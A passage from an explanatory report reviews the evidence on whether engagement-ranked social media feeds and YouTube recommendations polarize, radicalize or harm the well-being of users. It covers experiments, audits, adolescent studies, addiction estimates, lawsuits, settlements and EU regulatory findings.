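The volunteers in the Meta experiments had all been using ranked feeds beforehand. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced their views and the accounts they followed, three months without it might not undo either. The null results are good evidence that taking away ranking, reshares or like-minded posts does little to change the attitudes of people who already use Facebook. They are much weaker evidence about what happened when those people first got a ranked feed.

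Followed accounts can't explain all of Meta's null results, though. Nyhan and colleagues cut the number of posts people saw from their own side by a third, including posts from friends and Pages they already followed. If those sources had been keeping people polarized, the cut should have had some effect. Either the sources had little influence, or they had already shaped people's attitudes years before.

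Deactivation experiments remove exposure to followed accounts more completely, because participants stop using the platform. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election may have reduced votes for Trump, but that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

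The two sets of studies also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Neither found an effect on affective polarization. On some of Nyhan and colleagues' measures, people scored higher the more consistently they sided with their own camp. If both Democrats and Republicans had become slightly more conservative, Democrats' scores would have fallen and Republicans' scores would have risen, so the changes would have tended to cancel out.

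### Did the objective cause the conservative shift?

A feed that predicts likes and replies has no political goal, so a shift in one direction needs further explanation. Elon Musk had owned X for about nine months when the experiment began, and the company could have favoured conservative posts on purpose. Conservative accounts may also have written more of the kind of posts that any engagement ranking would promote.

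Twitter's ranking algorithm favoured the right before Musk bought the company. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Twitter staff and academics, which kept about two million users on a chronological feed. Compared with that feed, the algorithm gave more exposure to right-leaning politicians and news sources than to left-leaning ones. It did not seem to favour extreme groups, which is evidence against the idea that engagement ranking always promotes extremes. More recent audits with fake accounts, including one with 120 accounts during the 2024 election, also found a tilt to the right.

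Efstratiou and colleagues looked for the source of the tilt in the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. Most of those users leaned left, so the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. In the chronological feed, 94 participants saw Musk's posts, compared with 179 in the ranked feed. The ranked feed also increased the exposure of right-leaning accounts and reduced that of left-leaning ones, among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

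The researchers then compared 2,667 accounts to see what predicted these gains. The strongest predictor was whether Musk had replied to an account or reposted it since buying Twitter. He had done so for 17% of right-leaning accounts and 4% of left-leaning ones. Accounts with more agitating posts, meaning ones that stir up conflict, also gained exposure. On average, 30% of right-leaning accounts' posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. After the researchers adjusted for these and a few other differences, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones.

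This makes a deliberate preference for conservatives less likely but doesn't rule it out, because left-leaning accounts still lost exposure compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments. Musk's attention is also hard to interpret, because he may have replied to accounts that were already doing well in the ranked feed. He could also influence the feed without changing the code, since his account is the most widely seen on the platform and his replies bring other accounts an audience.

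A ranking that favors agitating posts could give the right more exposure even if it ignores politics. Suppose it shows agitating posts twice as often as others. With 30% of the right's posts and 22% of the left's agitating, the right gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.30 units of exposure per post and the left gets 0.78 + 0.22 × 2 = 1.22, a gain of about 7% for the right over the left. In Gauthier and colleagues' feeds later that year, conservative posts gained about 16% over liberal ones. The preference for agitating posts would have to be nearly five to one to produce that gap by itself.

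On a platform where the left wrote more of the agitating posts, the same ranking would favour the left. The political direction of the effect would depend on who writes such posts, so an engineer couldn't have predicted it from the objective. This is a fair example of a side effect that the designers left out of the objective. The ranking can produce it without any strategy for changing users, and neither X's experiment nor Meta's tested for such a strategy.

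Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can't isolate the effect of the objective, because X's ranked feed also adds posts from strangers and shows far fewer from news organizations. Both changes might affect opinions whatever the objective. Experiments that re-order a platform's ranked feed by a new criterion isolate the effect better. One of them, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), found that re-ordering feeds on X changed how people felt about the other political side, so affective polarization can respond to a feed within a short time.

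### Effects on whole societies, or over many years

According to the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, American affective polarization has grown by 1.1 SD nationwide, while changing Facebook's ranking altered it by less than 0.03 SD after about six weeks, when the first post-election survey began. Yet 0.03 SD every six weeks would add up to 1.1 SD in less than five years if the effect didn't fade. The Integrity Institute concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially, though the institute also sees other reasons to doubt that it did. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against a slow build-up.

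Changing one person's feed also leaves everyone else's unchanged. Iyer notes that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. If a ranked feed shows a friend an angry article and the friend shares it, the article reaches people with either kind of feed. Clementson argues that such experiments also miss changes in what people post.

The experiments would also miss very rare effects. About 231 million Americans used Facebook each month in late 2020. If the feed had turned one in 10,000 of them into a violent extremist, that would have been about 23,000 people nationwide, but only about two of the 23,377 participants in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment.

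Even the effects that experiments can measure may not persist as platforms change. The political scientist Kevin Munger writes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the 2020 experiments, because Facebook and Instagram have changed so much. Instagram adopted a far more algorithmic feed after the experiment, under pressure from TikTok. X has rewritten its ranking code since 2023, and Gauthier and colleagues say their results are specific to that platform and period.

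Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users, who would have no earlier exposure to confuse the comparison. The chronological users on X came closest to being new users. But the ranked feed was X's default, so many of them had probably used it before turning it off, and it may have influenced them before the experiment began.

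## Does YouTube lead viewers to extreme videos?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century." She said its recommendations led from videos of Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants, from Hillary Clinton videos to left-wing conspiracy theories, and from jogging to ultramarathons. YouTube had been ranking videos by watch time for about six years, and Tufekci thought it recommended increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching.

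A system that only predicts watch time for the next video could lead viewers to extreme videos without the planning described in Russell's strategy claim, if viewers stay longest when each video is slightly more extreme than the last. The theory depends on whether viewers behave this way and whether the videos change their beliefs.

### Bubbles, chambers and holes

An *echo chamber* is a setting in which people mostly hear from others who agree with them, whether by their own choice or because of software. A *filter bubble* forms when a recommender keeps offering people more of what they already watch. In a *rabbit hole*, the recommendations also become more extreme as the viewer goes on. For example, someone who watches a video against gun control and gets five more like it is in a filter bubble, or in a rabbit hole if the recommendations progress to a video claiming that a school shooting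 was staged.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) complain in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* that researchers don't use these terms consistently. Some measure a filter bubble by the average slant of the recommended videos, and others by whether recommendations become less varied over time. If eight out of ten videos YouTube showed a conservative viewer were always conservative, a study of slant would find a filter bubble, but a study of declining variety would not.

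The definition of a rabbit hole matters just as much. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) is based on records of what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in the second half of 2020 and what the site recommended to them. It covers "extremist" channels, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke, and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent on alternative videos. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

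| Condition | Participants | Share of all video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| Came from a less extreme type of channel | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| Did not subscribe to the new channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

The strictest definition gives one-seventeenth as many visits as the loosest when applied to the same people's clicks. Other researchers use different definitions. Megan Brown of New York University told Angwin, of the news site The Markup, that her team based its threshold on the 5th and 95th percentiles of ideology.

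Stray and colleagues prefer to study a loop in which what people engage with affects what the site shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. Most research on YouTube tests only one of these effects, so a study that finds heavily slanted recommendations doesn't contradict a study that finds no change in opinions.

### Following the links

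Early audits recorded which videos and channels YouTube recommended alongside others. *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* (O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues, 2013) found that people who opened an extreme right video were very likely to be recommended more. But this doesn't explain how they came to open the first one.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined whether recommendations lead from milder channels to extreme ones. It compared mainstream media with three groups of channels. The Intellectual Dark Web discusses subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views, the alt-lite flirts with white supremacist ideas but disowns them, and the alt-right embraces them. A program started at one channel and followed five recommendations at random. When it started from alt-lite channels, it reached the alt-right about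 4% of the time through recommended channels, but only 0.05% of the time through recommended videos. Even 0.05% is an overestimate, because the program ignored recommendations to channels outside the study, which made up more than three-quarters of the total.

The stronger evidence came from 72 million comments. Of the people who commented lightly on alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented on alt-lite channels and 7.6% on the Intellectual Dark Web. Mainstream media channels never supplied more than 6%. So some people did move towards more extreme channels. But these percentages don't show what share of alt-lite viewers moved on to the alt-right, or whether recommendations led them there.

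Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Extremism*, a study of 816 political channels. They found that YouTube favoured mainstream media and cable news over independent channels, and steered viewers away from extremist ones. They also objected to the use of comments as evidence, because few viewers comment and those who do may want to pick a fight. Jordan Peterson's most popular video, for example, had 4.7 million views and only 10,000 comments. The second objection seems weak, since Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had checked 900 random comments and found only five that criticized the video. Commenters may still differ from other viewers.

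Both teams collected recommendations without any viewing history. A preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), argues that such audits probably underestimate how often YouTube leads people to extreme channels, because they miss the feedback loop between what people watch and what YouTube recommends next.

### Accounts that imitate viewers

To include that loop, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, which are automated browsers that pose as viewers. Each watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece, then followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on which political figures were followed by the Twitter users who shared it.

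The sock puppets did encounter a filter bubble. When a very right-wing sock puppet opened the homepage, the first video was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time, and the equivalent figure for the very left was 58%. But the like-minded videos hardly became more extreme along the trail of recommendations, moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. Those accounts began near the ends of the scale, which left little room for movement, but the videos didn't become steadily more extreme for the more moderate accounts either.

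Recommendations to "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the sock puppets came across at least one. Small chances add up over many steps, so a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would give one viewer in three at least one encounter. But the list of problematic channels was broad and included socialists and religious conservatives as well as white nationalists.

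Sock puppets that accept every recommendation can't show what a person would have watched otherwise. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison using the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched a lot of far-right videos. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations instead, with one choosing the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

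On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen. The difference was small for centrists and larger for people who watched many far-right videos. For the top sidebar video, it grew by about 0.003 for each far-right video in the first 60, so 30 such videos would add 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisan scores.

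This is the best evidence that YouTube's recommender wasn't driving extreme viewing in this period, but the person's own path doesn't reflect preference alone. Someone who picks the one far-right video out of 30 suggestions is also using the recommender, and earlier recommendations may have helped form the taste. The experiment can therefore be evidence against a rabbit hole from that point on, but not against the claim of drift over the years before.

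In a second experiment, bots switched from watching videos in a far-right viewer's history to watching those in a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few were still on the homepage after 90. We might expect a system that had learned to keep people watching extreme videos to continue recommending them for longer.

### Who watches extremist channels?

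Only 6% of Chen and colleagues' participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6% of all participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel made 84.7% of the views of these videos. About 47% of the views came from outside YouTube, for example through links on other social media, but so did 41% of views of ordinary channels.

YouTube did recommend more extremist videos to people who were already watching them. On extremist videos, 41.1% of the recommendations pointed to other extremist videos, while people watching mainstream news or ordinary channels almost never got one. One percent of participants went down a rabbit hole that met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel. That is about a dozen people in the sample, but 1% of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 2.5 million. Watching one such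 video is very different from becoming an extremist.

Viewers of these channels tended to score high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey. Chen and colleagues' model predicts that someone with the lowest score watches 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week and someone with the highest watches 383. This suggests that people were resentful before they came to YouTube, but many of them had presumably been using the site for years by 2018, so the survey doesn't establish whether the resentment or the viewing came first.

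### Before and after 2019

In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the site's rules. The company later claimed that the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation through recommendations fell by 50%, and reported a 70% fall in watch time when the recommended videos came from channels they didn't subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these figures against people's behaviour.

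If the 70% figure is right, people had been spending more than three times as long on such videos before the change (1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3). So the effects could have been weak in 2020 but considerably stronger in 2018, when Tufekci was writing. The first large audits came too late to settle this, since Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations between May and July 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that testing the old system would require recreating YouTube as it was. The old system may also have led people to subscribe to channels and stay subscribed, much as people kept following accounts on X, and Chen and colleagues would count those subscribers as people who sought the channels out.

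A 2021 study, also led by Hosseinmardi, offers some evidence from before the change. It used Americans' browsing records from 2016 to 2019. On average, people didn't watch more radical videos as time passed or as a session went on, and those who watched them tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web. Between 36% and 41% of views came from outside YouTube, and about as many came from other YouTube videos. These findings make it unlikely that YouTube was radicalizing people on a large scale even then. But the records don't include what YouTube recommended, and an average could hide a small group whom YouTube did lead to radical videos.

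### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

The most direct test of persuasion is *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, in which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube. In the first three experiments, participants watched a real video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the rest only two did.

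The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

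However, the treatment was mild. Slanted recommendations changed the share of videos from one side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. In a session of five videos, that is about half a video at most, so a large change in opinions would have been surprising. The fourth experiment avoided this problem by giving people a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference, though moderates' opinions did depend modestly on which side the videos took.

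Liu and colleagues answer the complaint that a single session is too short by noting that their sessions averaged 23 minutes, while comparable persuasion studies, some of which found effects, typically showed people material for under two minutes. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects each video to persuade, but it doesn't address the slow accumulation that Tufekci described or the effect on rare susceptible viewers. The researchers also avoided topics such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, so they didn't test the videos that worry people most.

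### Shorts and TikTok

Liu and colleagues compare the fixed series in their fourth experiment to YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos, because participants couldn't choose what came next. The comparison is loose because real Shorts adapt to the viewer. According to Stray and colleagues, bots on TikTok get more of whatever researchers program them to watch, so personalization there resembles YouTube's.

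The reassuring results about rabbit holes on YouTube don't easily carry over to short-video feeds. Chen and colleagues and Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied people on computers, where much of the extremist viewing came through subscriptions and links from other sites. In an app that picks nearly every video, those routes presumably matter less and the recommender matters more. However, Stray and colleagues warn that tests with bots may overstate the danger, because people's viewing is more varied than that of a program that always watches the same kind of thing.

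### Supply and demand

The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips argue instead that some people already want extreme politics that television doesn't give them, and that YouTube lets anyone supply it cheaply and earn money from it. Audiences and creators then find each other. Munger and Phillips reject the idea that a video infects viewers like a "zombie bite". Their explanation fits the subscriptions and outside links in Chen and colleagues' data. It also fits research, cited by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, showing that after the right-wing network Parler closed, its users mostly found conspiracy content elsewhere.

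If Munger and Phillips are right, a better recommender would do less good than Tufekci's theory implies, because the audience would look for the videos anyway. But recommendations also affect supply, as political parties found with Facebook's 2018 formula. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) treats extremism as a product of what people watch and what creators make, both under incentives the platform sets. Like the feed experiments that Clementson criticized, the bot experiments can't detect this effect on supply.

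## Do engagement-driven feeds harm well-being?

A feed that doesn't affect people's politics may still make them unhappy or take up time they would rather have spent on something else. According to the side-effect claim, engagement ranking causes these harms. But most of the good evidence is about whether people feel better without social media altogether, or whether they use it more than they want to. Even if both are true, the ranking may not be the cause, because a site with a chronological feed could also make its users envious and keep them up too late.

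### Paying people to quit

In 2018 Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day for the users. They spent some of that time with friends and family and some watching television alone. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than people who had kept their accounts.

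*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with over 35,000 participants, from the weeks before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 SD on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and people who left Instagram improved by 0.041 SD. An effect of 0.06 SD would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 52nd percentile. According to Northeastern University's article on the study, the effect of leaving Facebook was 15% as large as that of the average psychological intervention, and the effect of leaving Instagram was 22% as large. These two percentages seem to be swapped, since Facebook had the larger effect.

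The comparison group also quit, but only for the first of the six weeks. If a week off has lasting benefits, the experiment understates the benefit of quitting. It could also overstate it, because participants knew whether they had quit, and those who had read that social media is bad for people may have expected to feel better without it. Leaving Facebook just before a bitter election may also be more of a relief than leaving it at an ordinary time.

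Reviews that pool smaller experiments differ on whether there is any effect. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. In 2025 Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten experiments on complete abstinence from social media, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant change in mood or life satisfaction. Another 2025 review by Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues included experiments that only limited people's use and found a small benefit.

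Much of this disagreement may come from the size of the experiments. A study needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, so a null result from 300 students is compatible with the effect Allcott and colleagues found. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch also objected that Ferguson's average mixed very short breaks with breaks of several weeks. A heavy user may feel worse on the first day without Instagram and better by the third week.

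### Facebook's arrival on campus

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread from college to college. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this gradual rollout in a 2022 study. They compared changes in students' answers to a health survey at colleges that got Facebook early with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers think the main reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

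This study measures Facebook's effect on a whole community, which the deactivation experiments can't. Someone who quits Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it, and may miss invitations or jokes as a result. On each campus, Facebook became available to everyone at about the same time, so the estimate includes its effects on friendships and on students who never joined. That might be why the estimate is larger than the 2020 result, although the product and its users had also changed a great deal by then.

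Facebook reached these colleges before it introduced its News Feed in September 2006, so students saw photographs by visiting each other's profiles. If Facebook made them unhappy, it did so without an algorithm choosing posts by predicted engagement. A ranked feed might make students' comparisons with each other worse by showing the most admired photographs first, but this study can't test that.

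### The dispute over adolescents

The most heated debate is about teenagers, whom the large deactivation experiments mostly left out. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety that began in several countries in the early 2010s. He thinks they replaced sleep and time with friends, and that girls suffered most because they spent more time on sites where users compare themselves with others. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book in *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and mostly found small, mixed or no associations. She added that where heavy users are more depressed, the depression may have come first.

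Studies that follow the same children over time can help show whether social media use or depression came first. Jason Nagata and colleagues published one in 2025, using surveys of nearly 12,000 American children who were nine or ten at the start. After a year in which a child used social media more than they usually did, their symptoms of depression tended to be slightly higher, but more depressed children didn't go on to use it more. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression a year later, in girls or in boys.

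Neither study assigned social media at random, so other factors could have affected the results. For example, a child whose parents are separating may go online more that year and be sadder the next. Both studies also relied on children's own reports of their use, which are inaccurate and could hide a real effect. The average effect on teenagers is probably small, but some of them could still be seriously harmed. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, the benefit of leaving Instagram came mainly from women under 25, which hints that harm may be concentrated in some groups. But that result came from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test.

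Haidt reasonably objects to the small estimates that if the harm comes from a whole school moving its social life online, a study comparing heavy and light users in that school will miss most of it, because the light users' friends are also on their phones. An age limit comes closer to testing this. Australia stopped under-16s from holding accounts on the largest platforms in December 2025, and the platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. That count doesn't measure how the teenagers felt. The effect is also hard to measure because the limit applied to the whole country on the same day, which left no similar group of Australian teenagers for comparison. Children just above and below the age limit are similar, but comparing them runs into the problem Haidt describes, because they have friends on both sides of the limit.

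### How much of the use is unwanted?

A person can enjoy social media, be unharmed by it and still wish to use it less. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in *Digital addiction* that such self-control problems cause about a third of social media use. They inferred this share, which can't be observed directly, from an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users.

For about three weeks, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The group cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, which suggests that using them is partly a habit that weakens with disuse.

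Another random group could set daily time limits on their own phones, which took effect the next day. Having the limits available cut use by 22 minutes a day, even though nobody was paid to cut back. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set a limit, since they could stop when they had had enough.

The two results can be combined. If $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes, then the limits had about the same effect as a payment of

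$2.50 × 22/56 = $0.98 an hour

So, very roughly, people behave as if someone were paying them a dollar an hour to keep scrolling. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's full model also includes habit. An hour of regretted scrolling today makes people want to scroll more tomorrow, so removing the temptation would reduce use by more than 22 minutes in the long run. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

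The calculation depends on the assumption that people are right when they set a limit and wrong when they later want to exceed it, much as Kleinberg and colleagues sided with the party guest who wanted the chips taken away. This is probably true for many people. But someone might set a strict limit out of guilt, ignore it for an evening and be happy with how they spent the time. The 31% also includes every source of temptation, such as boredom, notifications and the habit of reaching for the phone, so it isn't an estimate of how much use the ranking causes.

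The result fits the proxy claim well. If people would rather have avoided nearly a third of the minutes they spent, a system that counts every minute as a benefit is making a large error.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that even if people had perfect self-control, their use of a platform would be a poor guide to whether it makes them better off. A student may use TikTok only because everybody else does and missing what they are all talking about would be worse than using it.

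To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much someone would have to pay them to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They also asked how much the students would pay, or want to receive, for everyone at their university to leave, themselves included. The method gave students a reason to answer honestly. The averages below come from the 2023 version of the paper, except for the last row, which follows from the other two.

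| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Cost of being the only one to leave, compared with everyone leaving | $87 | $57 |

By the usual economic measure, TikTok was worth $59 to the average student who used it, but the same students would have paid $28 for a world without it. The two figures are consistent because the $59 mostly reflects the value of not being left out. Being off TikTok while others use it is $87 worse for these students than having no TikTok at all.

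The students were young, they were valuing only four weeks, and they may have struggled to imagine a campus without Instagram. Still, the published version also concludes that both platforms leave their users worse off once the effect on non-users is counted.

A platform can't detect such a trap from engagement, because students use the platform willingly. Surveys about individual posts wouldn't reveal it either, since a student might give five stars to every video on TikTok and still wish that TikTok didn't exist. Improving the ranking could even make the trap worse, if a better feed gives everyone more to talk about and those who stay away miss more. But the trap doesn't require an engagement-maximizing algorithm, and students might have felt the same about Facebook in 2005.

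### Changing only the feed

Experiments that change the ranking while leaving people on the platform have found no effect on well-being so far. Gauthier and colleagues found none when they switched X's algorithm on or off, and neither did the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative rankings on several platforms. The extra anger in Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit was a reaction to single posts just after people had read them, and such a reaction can pass without affecting how people later feel about their lives.

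These null results do not rule out a small harm. Leaving Facebook completely improved people's mood by 0.06 SD. If the ranking accounted for a third of that, an experiment would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, and Gauthier and colleagues had 4,965 in total. The ranking could also do more harm than 0.06 SD, because people who leave Facebook lose the pleasant parts too. For example, if seeing friends' news makes people 0.05 SD happier and the ranking makes them 0.11 SD less happy, quitting would improve mood by only 0.06 SD. An effect as large as 0.11 SD would be easier to detect, but nobody has found one.

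There is better evidence that design affects how much time people spend. In Kalra's experiment in India, people used the platform less when they were shown random posts, and Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that Netflix users watched less a day, in shorter sessions, after researchers had them turn off autoplay. Whether this was good for them depends on what the lost time was worth. If they lost the third of their use that they would have liked to avoid, they were better off, but a dull feed also drives away people who were enjoying themselves. Researchers could find out by combining the two methods, changing the ranking for one group and then measuring whether those people still wanted limits on their own use. If engagement ranking causes the self-control problem, people with a different ranking should need those limits less.

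### The engagement targets

Lawsuits have made public documents that researchers could not have obtained by asking. Jurors in Los Angeles saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg set goals of increasing the time people spent on the company's products by more than a tenth. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since given up such goals. In 2024 National Public Radio reported on internal TikTok documents that Kentucky had failed to redact properly in a court filing. TikTok had found that a person was likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos, which could take less than 35 minutes because a video can be as short as eight seconds. The company had also tested a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after an hour, and their average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok complained that the filing quoted its documents selectively.

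TikTok's tool reduced use by a minute and a half, compared with 22 minutes in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, where participants chose their own limits in advance. TikTok's tool interrupted people who were already watching and let them continue.

Other court filings describe a study Meta ran around 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta dropped the project. The plaintiffs say Meta buried the evidence, while Meta says the method was flawed because participants already expected Facebook to be bad for them. That is a real weakness, and the published deactivation experiments have it too.

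The documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted. When the people in charge set a target for minutes spent, a feed that increases those minutes is working as intended, and the objective isn't incomplete because an engineer overlooked something. The documents are much weaker evidence of harm, because a target of 12% more viewing is bad for people only if the additional viewing is bad for them.

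### Verdicts and settlements

Thousands of American families, schools and states have sued the platforms over addictive design. The courts group similar lawsuits and try a few "bellwether" cases first to help estimate what the rest are worth. Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026) and ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) describe the main results.

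| Case | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, against Meta and YouTube | A Los Angeles jury awards $6 million in March |
| New Mexico against Meta | A jury sets a penalty of $375 million in March, and a judge orders a further $567 million in August |
| US states and territories against Meta | Meta settles for up to $17.1 billion in August |
| Alabama against TikTok | TikTok settles for $116.2 million in September, or $300 million if enough other states settle too |
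| Two teenagers against Snap, Meta, TikTok and YouTube | All four companies settle by early November, on secret terms |

ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge in Los Angeles refused to overturn K.G.M.'s verdict and that both companies have appealed. In New Mexico, the judge also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day.

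Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no notifications during school hours and limits on showing "like" counts. The $17 billion is roughly what Meta earned in a month in 2025. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, note that the company admitted no wrongdoing. About $5 billion of the settlement depends on whether the states get Meta's competitors to accept similar terms. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its rivals. But the clause makes some sense if the platforms are in a collective trap too. As the toxic-content experiment showed, a company that makes its feed less engaging may just send people to another one.

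The jury in the K.G.M. case had to decide whether the companies' conduct harmed one person, so its verdict does not prove that social media harms teenagers in general. Under California law, the jury only had to find that the conduct was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in her harm, even if other things contributed as much.

Suppose a million teenagers use an app, and it raises the share who become depressed from 10% to 10.5%. The app has harmed 5,000 people, and 105,000 of its users are depressed. Any of the 105,000 could sue, and a jury would have to judge from the details of that person's life whether the app was responsible. The average effect is tiny, about 0.03 SD, whether the jury correctly finds for one of the 5,000 or wrongly finds for one of the other 100,000. We can't tell from a verdict for either side whether the jury was right or how large the average effect is. But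 a tiny average effect shouldn't reassure anyone too much, since 5,000 more depressed teenagers is a lot.

The damages don't measure harm either. In New Mexico, each violation counted separately towards the $375 million, so the total depends on how many violations the jury found. Juries also consider a whole product, but to blame the ranking, one would need to know that the ranking itself caused the harm. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature caused her harm, which is the companies' best defence.

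Eric Goldman, another law professor, points out that settlements make even a long series of verdicts an unrepresentative sample. Companies presumably settle the cases they most fear losing, or those with the most embarrassing documents, so the cases that reach a jury are not typical.

### The European Commission's objection to watch time

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets regulators intervene without showing that anyone was harmed. It requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this for features such as infinite scroll. In July it reached the same preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it said that teenagers can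 easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, and suggested turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented".

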